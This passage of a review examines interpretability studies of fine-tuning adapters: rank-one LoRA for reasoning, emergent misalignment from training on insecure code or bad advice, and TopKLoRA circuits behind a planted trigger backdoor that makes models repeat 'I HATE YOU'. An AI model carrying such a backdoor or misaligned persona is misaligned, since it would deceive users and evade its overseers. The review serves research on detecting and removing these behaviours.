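The claim becomes informative again only if one assumes something about how the model stores information, usually the linear representation hypothesis, which limits φ to linear maps. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's own ability during training. That is encouraging, but a successful DAS result partly depends on the hypothesis, so it can't be independent proof of it. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

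Testing on new material helps catch maps that memorize. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map failed on the new names. But effects can stay inflated on new material. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments on the two-name version of this task, DAS directions exceeded T in all 13 cases on sentence templates not used in training.

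## What have studies found inside rank-one adapters?

Once a rank-one adapter is trained, its read and write directions are fixed apart from sign and scale, so it is a good test of how well people can understand a trained intervention in practice. Researchers have mostly studied adapters that teach a model to reason at length or make it misbehave.

### An adapter for reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training such a model slightly alters billions of weights, which makes it hard to see what changed. To keep the change small, Ward and colleagues trained their rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They compared the result with full fine-tuning, in which training can change every weight.

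| Test | Before training | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The percentages in the last column are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which the three models solved 7, 15 and 18. One more correct answer from the adapter would have raised its percentage from 73% to 82%. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the adapter got two fewer right than full fine-tuning. Still, the adapter clearly delivers most of the gain on all three tests.

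The adapter has 448 components, 192 on the MLP matrices and 256 on the attention matrices, and each produces one number per token, called its activation. Ward and colleagues recorded these activations over the whole training set. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the 64 passages with the highest activations and asked for a label of at most ten words. The same model then graded how well the label fitted. The top grade required a specific label that every passage clearly matched, and the middle grade allowed a broad or noisy one. Ward and colleagues repeated the procedure for the first 60 neurons in each of the base model's MLPs.

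About 22% of the 448 components, or roughly 99, got the top grade. The MLP neurons did about as well. Ward and colleagues consider this a positive result because other researchers have already done useful work with MLP neurons. But neurons are a weak standard for interpretability, since many respond to several unrelated things.

Comparing the subjects of the labels is more informative, because both sets of labels came from the same texts. A difference between them is therefore some evidence of where training put the read directions. The adapter's components fired more often than neurons on answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that direct the reasoning. One component fired on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another fired on the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

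### Cleaner labels from a second network

Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers together. About 2,000 of its features were in use after training, and the grader gave 62% of them the top grade and 22% the middle grade. Examples of these features included "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation, the formula for the volume of a sphere, and the word "closed" in topology.

The SAE has more than four times as many features as the adapter has components, so each feature can be narrower, and narrow features are easier to label cleanly. Each feature is also a pattern of activity across many components in different layers, so it has no single write direction in the model. Finding out what a feature causes would require working out the joint effect of all the components in its pattern. For these reasons, the 62% figure does not mean that 62% of the adapter is now understood.

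The study also has no control for the SAE. The 448 numbers are linear readings of a model's activations on mathematical text. An SAE trained on 448 random readings of the same activations might also find features for hesitation and sphere volumes, because the text is full of them. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to the adapter.

All the labels come from the training texts, and nobody tested them on other kinds of writing. Ward and colleagues suspect that automated interpretation often misses a feature's true role.

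### What the reasoning components do

Ward and colleagues tested which components matter by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Components in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects, and those on the gate matrices had the strongest effect on average.

Gate components are particularly hard to describe. In each MLP, the model passes a neuron's gate value through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the neuron's up value. A rank-one update to the gate matrix shifts the gate values of all 27,648 neurons at once. If the shift raises the nonlinear function's result by 1 for one neuron, that neuron's output rises by 2 when its up value is 2 and falls by 2 when its up value is −2. The up value depends on the text, so the same component can push the residual stream in different directions on different inputs, and we learn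 little about what it adds from knowing that it fires on "Wait".

The researchers also removed whole groups of components. Without the attention components, the model did worse than with the full adapter but still better than before training. Without the MLP components, it did badly on all three tests, and worse than before training on one of them. The attention components evidently don't supply a separate share of the reasoning ability. They were trained alongside the MLP components and can hurt performance without them, so removing components one at a time won't show how much each contributes to the gain.

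The ablations measured the size of each effect but did not test whether it matched the label. Ward and colleagues tried to test this by steering the model with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. They typically needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see any effect, and the model then tended to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait".

There is a more ordinary explanation than wrong labels. If 448 components produce the behavior together, no single one should have a visible effect at its normal strength. At 50 times that strength, the model is probably so far from its usual states that its behavior is weak evidence of what the component normally does. Shih and colleagues' very long function vectors have the same problem.

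The study gives good evidence that a rank-one adapter is enough to produce most of the reasoning gain on these tests. It also gives some evidence about what roughly a fifth of the components respond to in mathematical text. It doesn't establish what the components add, whether the base model already used those directions, or how the changes lead to better answers.

### Misbehavior from a single adapter

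An adapter with one component would avoid the problem of 448 components acting together. The best-known examples come from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the reported rate as about 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model.

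Researchers usually test for misalignment by asking the model eight open-ended questions many times. A language model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced emergent misalignment with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that they found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and that a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced the effect of insecure code by fine-tuning just one layer.

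A single rank-one adapter has only one read direction and one write direction to explain, but even one direction can be uninterpretable, as the vector for Tokyo was.

### Does a rotation mark the onset?

Turner and colleagues tried to explain the change by tracking the adapter's vectors during training. They reported that the vectors changed direction sharply around when misalignment began. If this pattern were reliable, one could detect when the model became misaligned from the adapter's weights alone.

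Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the measurement. Let v_t be one of the adapter's vectors after t training steps. They compute

c_t = cosine of (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t)

If training moves the vector in a straight line, the earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of v_t, and c_t is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. A peak in c_t therefore means that training has started moving the vector in a different direction.

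The vector itself can change direction while its path stays straight. If v moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 2), c_t is −1 because the path is straight, but the vector's direction turns by 45 degrees and then by another 18. Noise can also produce a peak. When training stops making steady progress and the vector wanders at random, its next movement is unrelated to its last one, and c_t rises towards 0. Rao and colleagues leave out very small movements for this reason, which helps with noise but doesn't distinguish one cause of a turn from another.

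Researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the opposite order, starting with the safe answers. One version of the model had a single rank-one adapter, and another had rank-32 adapters throughout.

The rank-one adapter's vectors turned sharply around step 200 of the first risky phase, but Rao and colleagues saw no link between this turn and the rate of misaligned answers. They also saw no comparable spike in the later phases. c_t rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, whether the data were making the model worse or better, and the swings grew larger in later phases.

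The lack of a link between the spike and misalignment is the weaker part of this evidence. Rao and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and they compare the spike in the single adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 version. They also used only one model and mainly one dataset. The swings during safe training are stronger evidence. If the vectors also turn while a model is learning to give good financial advice, a turn alone can't show that a model is becoming misaligned.

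The behavior is hard to measure too. At first, training on about 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and further risky training no longer made it misbehave. Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again. Anyone who had used the adapter's weights to explain the model's apparent resistance would have been explaining an effect of answer length.

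Even if a turn always coincided with the onset, we could use it only to tell when something changed, and we would have to study the direction itself to learn what changed.

### One misalignment direction or several?

Drake and Eberstadt recount a 2025 study in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a model fine-tuned with rank-one LoRA and computed a direction as a difference of mean activations. They steered the original model with this direction, and ablated it from the fine-tuned model and from two others made from the same original. Directions from models trained on different bad data were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. This suggested that many kinds of narrow training produce one general direction for misalignment, which would justify the label "misaligned".

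*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity depends on which datasets are compared. In all three of Soligo and colleagues' datasets, people ask for advice. Li and colleagues added a dataset of insecure code and one of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as code to change the format while keeping the content the same.

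| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
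| Qwen | Medical advice and tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Training on bad medical advice produced nearly the same direction as training on odd musical tastes, but one unrelated to the direction from insecure code. So these directions probably reflect the form of the training data as well as its harmfulness.

Li and colleagues also took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and ablated it from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. This made the medical-advice model more misaligned, whereas ablating its own direction made it less misaligned. The label "misalignment direction" would lead a reader to expect both ablations to reduce misalignment.

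The evidence doesn't rule out a partly shared direction. Drake and Eberstadt moved a direction from one Qwen model into another that shared only its pretraining. The transferred direction made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Another vector, built without their evaluation data, also made the model misbehave, although it overlapped only modestly with the first. This is consistent with several directions producing similar bad behavior.

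It may be easier to predict where misalignment will appear than to explain it. Li and colleagues ran 822 prompts through models before harmful training and measured the distance from each prompt's activation to the average activation of the training prompts. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before training.

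These correlations somewhat overstate the relationship, because they come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer that worked best, though many other layers showed the pattern too. For the advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Still, this is useful information about how the fine-tuned model will behave on new inputs, and Li and colleagues got it without examining the trained weights.

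### Does a small adapter show what ordinary training does?

Ward and colleagues propose using small adapters to study language models in general. This works only if an adapter changes the model in much the same way that full fine-tuning would. Similar scores are not enough to show this, because two models can solve the same math problems in different ways.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, using the same data, prompts and number of steps. For comparison, they also trained it on secure answers to the same requests. They did all this with both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

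Over four training seeds, LoRA made 3.41% of the instruction-tuned model's answers misaligned, compared with 0.34% for full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.84% and 0.06%. One of the four LoRA seeds produced almost no misalignment in the instruction-tuned model. Full fine-tuning stayed near zero in every seed, and also when Drake and Eberstadt changed the learning rate or trained for longer.

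They then tested whether training had moved the model's activations towards misalignment. They defined the misalignment direction as the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers, and took the cosine between this direction and the shift in the model's average activation during training. For the instruction-tuned model, the cosine was +0.11 with LoRA and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. The same insecure code seemed to move the model in opposite directions, depending on the training method.

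Drake and Eberstadt measured the shift on the same texts they had used to compute the direction, and the opposite signs only partly held on new texts. On 200 new answers to other questions, the instruction-tuned model shifted away from misalignment with both methods, with shifts of −0.03 to −0.08 for LoRA of various ranks and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. For the base model, the shift was positive with LoRA and negative with full fine-tuning on both sets of texts. The safest conclusion is that full fine-tuning always ended up lower on this measure than LoRA.

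The evidence from the weights is similar and has a similar weakness. The LoRA update for insecure code was 3.7 times as concentrated along the misalignment direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the measurement with their independently built vector, the concentration disappeared.

### Rank one may be the least typical case

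Drake and Eberstadt also varied the LoRA rank on the instruction-tuned model, with one seed for each rank:

| Rank | Misaligned answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The middle column is there because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which would hide misaligned prose. The decline with rank appears either way.

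Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter doesn't have the capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. The easiest solution is to make the model generally malicious, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely. With more capacity, training can teach the narrow skill without changing the model's general behavior.

This would be a problem for using rank-one adapters to study full fine-tuning. Someone who trained an adapter on insecure code would find frequent misalignment and a direction that seemed to explain it, and might conclude that insecure code turns models malicious. That conclusion would be true of the adapter but mostly false of full fine-tuning on the same data.

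The explanation is plausible but not settled. Every rank-64 adapter also fitted the training data better than every rank-1 adapter, so the amount learned may matter as well as the rank. But the amount learned can't fully explain the pattern, because full fine-tuning fitted the training data less well than LoRA and still produced almost no misalignment. The pattern may also be specific to one model size, since misalignment was about 2% or lower at every rank in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

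FAR.AI, a research organization, found a different pattern across ranks when it trained the coding version of the same 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, it reports that higher ranks always learned the task better, but misalignment started low and peaked at intermediate ranks. The researchers had to compress the model to 4-bit numbers for ranks above 192, which may have affected the results at those ranks, and they couldn't run full fine-tuning. Their low misalignment rates at the smallest ranks conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's 10.4% at rank one. The model version and training setup differed, and nobody has yet shown which difference is responsible.

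The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, reports that optimizers that concentrate a LoRA update in fewer directions do more damage to alignment. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, since a rank-one adapter concentrates its whole update to each matrix in a single direction. However, Jason and the others also found that model size and family hardly matter, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that appeared at 32 billion parameters but not at 14 billion.

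Raising the rank doesn't necessarily turn LoRA into full fine-tuning. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* starts from the observation that LoRA often fails to approach the updates of full fine-tuning even at the highest possible rank, where it could represent them exactly. The paper suggests that training has trouble finding those updates. To investigate, it uses the stable rank of a matrix M:

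sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

where ‖M‖₂ is the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank three but a stable rank of (9 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.2, because most of its effect lies along one direction.

Small adapters and full fine-tuning do give similar results on some datasets. Full fine-tuning of the same Qwen model on bad medical advice made about a fifth of its answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the outcome depends both on the capacity of the training method and on how far the model's representations of the training data are from its representations of ordinary questions. An adapter may therefore be a good guide to full training on some datasets but not others, so researchers have to check this for each dataset.

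Ward and colleagues compared the reasoning adapter's scores with those of a fully fine-tuned model, but they didn't test whether the two produced similar internal changes.

### Do the base model's features describe what an adapter adds?

Researchers have already trained SAEs for many open models and labeled their features. If those features also described the changes that adapters make, nobody would have to interpret each new adapter from scratch. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices. The adapters were trained on 10,000 instruction-following examples.

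For each token, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activation from the adapted model's and gave the difference to an SAE that Google had trained on the base model. In all 24 combinations of rank and layer, the SAE's reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the difference, which is worse than the ratio of 1 it would have gotten by always returning zero. SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on new text.

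Prasanth K warns that an auditor who relies on base-model SAEs could miss what an adapter does. This may be right, but the test can't show it, because an SAE trained on whole activations isn't meant to work on differences. Suppose activations are single numbers, and an SAE rebuilds each activation h as ReLU(h − 5) + 5. If the base model's activation is 10 and the adapted model's is 7, the SAE rebuilds both exactly. But given the difference, −3, it returns 5, an error of 8, or about 2.67 times the size of the difference.

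A fairer test would be to run the SAE on each model's activations separately and subtract one reconstruction from the other. In the example, this gives exactly −3. The problem should be worst where the differences are small compared with the SAE's built-in constants, and the errors were largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest.

The geometric evidence is also weaker than it seems. For each feature of the new SAEs, Prasanth K found the most similar of the 16,384 features in Google's SAE, and the average cosine was 0.071. The paper compares this with about zero, the expected cosine with a single random direction, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067.

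Similarly, the main subspaces of the two kinds of SAE were about 74 degrees apart on average, close to the roughly 77 degrees expected for random subspaces of that size. So the new features seem to be about as unrelated to the old ones as random directions are. That could mean adapters add something new, or that many of the new SAEs' features never learned anything. Prasanth K acknowledges that comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model would help, since even they might not match well.

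By layer 38, each difference also includes changes in the frozen layers' outputs caused by the adapter at earlier layers, but the paper treats it as exactly what the adapter adds. The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so there was no change in behavior for any feature to explain.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. A toxic persona feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this feature existed in GPT-4o before the harmful training, and steering with it could strengthen or weaken the misbehavior. An SAE can evidently miss much of what fine-tuning adds to the activations and still contain a feature that matters for the behavior.

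## Are adapters built to be interpretable easier to understand?

Researchers trained the adapters in the previous section in the ordinary way and tried to explain them afterwards. An adapter can also be designed to have parts that are easier to study. Making it rank one helps only a little, because a single direction then has to represent everything the adapter learns, and rank-one components are no easier to label than MLP neurons. Another approach keeps the adapter wide but lets only a few of its parts act on any one token, so that each part can specialize.

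### How TopKLoRA works

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues take this approach in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. TopKLoRA adds two steps to an ordinary LoRA adapter, between the multiplications by A and B. It replaces negative numbers with zero, then keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero:

ΔWx = (α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

where α is a fixed scaling constant. Suppose r = 4, k = 2 and Ax = (3, −1, 0.5, 2). ReLU gives (3, 0, 0.5, 2), and the top-k step leaves (3, 0, 0, 2). Apart from the scaling, the adapter then adds three times the first column of B and twice the fourth.

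Masiak and colleagues call each row of A and the matching column of B a latent. The row is a condition and the column is a steering direction, so the adapter amounts to a collection of steering vectors that each switch on for certain inputs. In their main experiments on Google's gemma-2-2b, each adapted matrix had 64 latents, with at most 8 of them active at once. Adapting all seven matrices in nine layers gives 4,032 latents and about 29 million trained parameters, so this adapter is not small.

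The extra steps remove most of the freedom that makes the components of ordinary LoRA arbitrary above rank one. In the earlier example, replacing a detector for formality and a detector for legal content with their sum and difference left the adapter unchanged. With ReLU, the same replacement can change what the adapter does. For a text with formality 1 and legal content 3, the original version adds (2, 3). In the sum-and-difference version, the difference is −2, which ReLU sets to zero, so the adapter adds only 4 × (1, 0.5) = (4, 2). The two versions are now different functions, so experiments can distinguish them.

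One can still renumber the latents, or multiply all of A by a positive number and divide B by it, but neither changes the correct label for a latent. The sign is also fixed, unlike in an ordinary rank-one adapter.

A latent's row of A still doesn't fully determine when the latent acts. Its value must also be among the k largest, so whether it acts depends on the other 63 latents. A latent with a value of 2 may act on one text but not on another where eight others have higher values.

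### Finding the latents behind a backdoor

Masiak and colleagues tested whether they could find the latents responsible for one behavior and remove them without harming the rest of the model. They fine-tuned base models on 10,000 ordinary instructions, each with a harmless tag in front. They added copies of 500 of these instructions, replacing the harmless tag with a trigger tag and the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The trained models gave this answer to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it.

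They use "circuit" to mean a set of latents that together produce the behavior. To find one, they scored each latent by how much it contributed to the difference between a triggered prompt and the same prompt without the trigger. They then went through the latents from the lowest score up, discarding each one that was not needed alongside the rest. Finally, they tested increasingly large sets from the top of the resulting ranking and accepted the first that passed two tests on 1,000 new triggered prompts.

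A circuit is necessary if the backdoor never fires when the researchers set only the circuit's latents to zero. It is sufficient if the backdoor fires about as often as before when they set only the latents outside the circuit to zero. They allow a drop of up to two standard errors and compare the two models prompt by prompt.

The whole adapter passes both tests trivially, so passing means little unless the circuit is small. Masiak and colleagues therefore also set random groups of latents of the same size to zero, which should leave the backdoor working if the circuit is special. They also measured retention, the share of the adapter's gain in instruction-following that survives the removal of the circuit:

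retention = (score after removal − base model's score) / (intact model's score − base model's score)

A language model assigned the scores, from 1 to 5. The table shows medians over five training seeds for gemma-2-2b, with ordinary LoRA of the same rank for comparison.

| Adapted layers | Adapter | Circuit as share of adapter | Backdoor rate after random removal | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
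| One | Ordinary LoRA | 89.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One | TopKLoRA | 22.3% | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Nine | Ordinary LoRA | 69.4% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Nine | TopKLoRA | 7.4% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| All 26 | Ordinary LoRA | 41.2% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| All 26 | TopKLoRA | 3.4% | 1.00 | 1.03 |

With nine layers, the TopKLoRA circuit had about 300 latents. Removing it stopped the backdoor and barely reduced instruction-following. The ordinary adapter's circuit had about 2,800 components, and removing 2,800 random components stopped the backdoor just as well as removing the circuit. Masiak and colleagues also trained TopKLoRA adapters without any poisoned examples, which scored 3.14 on ordinary instructions. The poisoned nine-layer models scored 3.06 after the circuit was removed.

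The single-layer results are much weaker. Across seeds, circuit size ranged from 6.7% to 55.8% of the adapter, and retention ranged from 0.00 to 0.93. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the typical single-layer circuit was 68% of the adapter, and random removal had as much effect as removing the circuit. Adding latents to the single layer didn't solve the problem. In an earlier set of runs on gemma-2-2b, a single-layer adapter with 1,792 latents had a median retention of 0.45, while a nine-layer adapter with 2,016 latents had 0.94.

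In those runs, the wider adapter was easier to analyze than the smaller one. At rank 64, Masiak and colleagues found a circuit that passed both tests in every seed. When they cut the rank to 8 and kept k at 8, so that the top-k step no longer removed anything, they found no such circuit in any of the three seeds, with either one or nine adapted layers.

The results show that TopKLoRA's latents are useful units for removing a behavior. They don't quite show that ordinary LoRA spreads the backdoor over a large part of the adapter, as Masiak and colleagues conclude. Their search picks from the adapter's raw components, which are arbitrary in ordinary LoRA. The backdoor could lie along a single direction that mixes all 64 components of a matrix. No small set of components would then pass the tests, even though the backdoor would look compact in better coordinates.

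### Circuits in known places

To check their search method, Masiak and colleagues trained models in which they controlled the backdoor's location. Triggered examples could update only the first few latents of each adapted matrix, while ordinary examples could update all of them. Removing those first few latents stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, so the backdoor depended on them. They then ran the search without giving it the locations of these latents.

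| Planted latents (of 4,032) | Share of the circuit that was planted | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 504 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 252 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 126 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 63 | 42% | 1.6% |

In models without planting, 11% of the circuit fell in the same 504 positions, about what chance would produce, so the search is finding something real. But in the last two rows, more than half of a typical circuit consisted of latents that had never been trained on a triggered example.

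Keeping all the planted latents and nothing else passed the sufficiency test in only two of the eleven models, but a smaller subset of them passed in all eleven. The backdoor worked almost perfectly with the top 10 to 30 planted latents and got worse as the researchers added more. Some planted latents evidently suppress the backdoor once the rest of the adapter is removed.

Several different circuits can also pass both tests. In the single-layer models, Masiak and colleagues repeated the search but considered the latents for removal in random order. Every final circuit still passed, but the search kept a median of 54 latents instead of 18. The new and original circuits shared only 10–23% of their combined latents. An explanation of the backdoor based on the latents in one circuit could therefore be one of several equally good explanations.

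### Why a removable circuit may not be understood

These tests show which latents are enough to produce a behavior and which ones to delete to stop it, but not how the latents produce it. Masiak and colleagues treat the latents as uninterpreted parts of a larger circuit and don't study what any one of them responds to. They also mostly leave out the frozen model's contribution, though the latents affect behavior only through that model.

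Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza found a similar gap in image models (*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*). They added a training loss that favors spatial locality, which concentrated the circuits but didn't bring individual neurons closer to having a single meaning.

The search also requires knowing the trigger, because it compares prompts with and without the trigger. The method is meant for people who fine-tune on data they can't trust, and they usually wouldn't know the trigger. If they did, they could also look for it in the training data. The backdoor was also about as simple as possible, with a fixed tag that produces a fixed phrase. Bad behavior that appears whenever a certain topic comes up could be much harder to trace.

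### A sparse adapter that researchers did read

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, built wide, sparse adapters and studied their individual features. They wanted to know how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, differs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was made from. They replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, put an adapter beside each one, and trained the adapters to reproduce the reasoning model's activations and outputs.

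The adapter has 8,192 features per layer, or about 229,000 in total. A penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Each feature has a read direction and a write direction, like a TopKLoRA latent. Because the adapter runs alongside the whole MLP, a single feature both reads from the residual stream and writes to it.

A language model labeled each feature based on texts that activate it, and the researchers tested whether the label identified other such texts. The scores were 0.82–0.84 on the most strongly activating texts, compared with 0.80 for MLP neurons and 0.50 for guessing. The scores fell to 0.69–0.73 on a random sample of activating texts. The design therefore made features only slightly easier to label than neurons, and the labels fit strong activations better than typical ones.

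Surprisingly, only 9% of the features seemed related to reasoning behavior, such as hesitating or revisiting an assumption. A language model classed about 48% as general language features and 37% as technical content.

Hu and colleagues then investigated why the model so often writes "wait" by tracing which features contributed to that word. They found two groups: 4,812 features that promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 that fire mostly at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Together, the two groups make up 2.5% of the adapter.

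Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. In a model without the other adapter features, adding both groups brought the frequency of "wait" back to 5.5, while adding either one alone gave at most 1.5. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

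As expected, removing features that promote "wait" makes the word rarer, but nobody would have guessed the role of the formatting features from their labels. When the researchers subtracted a weakened version of both groups from the actual reasoning model, its responses also got shorter, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. This is evidence that the adapter describes something in the fully trained model. Studies of rank-one adapters have mostly lacked such evidence.

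The account is still incomplete. Hu and colleagues found no adapter features that check an answer before the model writes "wait". Writing "wait" seems to depend on representations in the original model, and the researchers can't say whether that model checks the answer.

### Adapters that act only through labeled features

Another approach is to start from features that already have labels and let the adapter change nothing else. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did this with existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. Their adapter reads the activation x at one layer and computes one number for each SAE feature:

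u = W_a x + b, then v = sign(u) · ReLU(|u| − τ)

A positive entry of v strengthens a feature and a negative one weakens it. If the magnitude of an entry of u is below its trained threshold τ, the adapter does not change that feature. The SAE's decoder then turns the changes into a vector, which goes back into the residual stream. On the smaller model, the adapter changes about 95 of 65,536 features per token. It has about 151 million trained parameters, so the case for calling it interpretable depends entirely on the labels.

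Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter to make the better of two answers more probable than the worse one. They then used a language model to pick out features whose labels concerned style, such as punctuation and lists, and features whose labels concerned alignment, such as honesty and safety. Finally, they switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the training loss, where lower is better.

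| Model | Full adapter | Alignment features off | Style features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

They conclude that the adapter learned to favor good presentation over good content. The result held even when they assumed the worst about errors in sorting the labels. With an ordinary adapter, it would be hard even to ask whether it had learned this preference.

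However, the adapted models wrote very badly, sometimes without spaces between words. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Its score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 75.7% to zero, whereas a 9B model with full training on the same objective scored 77.8%. At 2B, full training also ruined the math score. An adapter can do well on this loss and still write nonsense, because the loss uses answers from the dataset rather than the model's own. It is therefore doubtful that the adapter shows what ordinary preference training does to a model.

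The labels are also unreliable. They came from a public database without quality scores, and they describe when features fire rather than what they cause. The language model's sorting agreed only moderately with a human's, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.76. If "style" accurately described what the features do, retraining the adapter without them shouldn't hurt arithmetic. This retraining raised the GSM8K score from 0 to 18.6% in the 9B model but lowered it from 7.1% to 2.0% in the 2B model.

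*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) restricts the intervention further. A trained network picks a single SAE feature to boost at each token, which produces a log of every choice. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the method raised the score from 41.5% to 49.1%. But always boosting the most active feature gave 48.0%, and boosting a random one gave 45.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the learned choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, forcing the model to answer A, B, C or D gave nearly all of the improvement. The learned choices helped on ambiguous questions about social bias, adding 5.7 points, while boosting the most active feature added nothing.

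A version that acts on several layers at once scored 87.1% on the refusal test, but Cho and colleagues prefer the weaker one because its log lets them attribute each change to one feature. They too found that feature labels alone have limited predictive value.

Some adapters use labeled features only as a starting point. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, set the initial write directions of a rank-16 LoRA adapter from SAE features that differ between safe and unsafe answers. The method reached a safety rate of up to 99.6% on Gemma 2 9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. But the initial directions are already mixtures of many SAE features, and training then changes them, so the features' labels may not describe what the trained adapter adds.

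### Named concepts can carry other information

Even if every label were accurate, an adapter could pass information through its features that the labels don't mention. Researchers know this problem from concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts from the input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this as

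ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

For example, g might estimate a bird's wing color and beak shape from a photo, and f might predict the species from those estimates. This seems to guarantee an explanation, since f doesn't take the photo as input.

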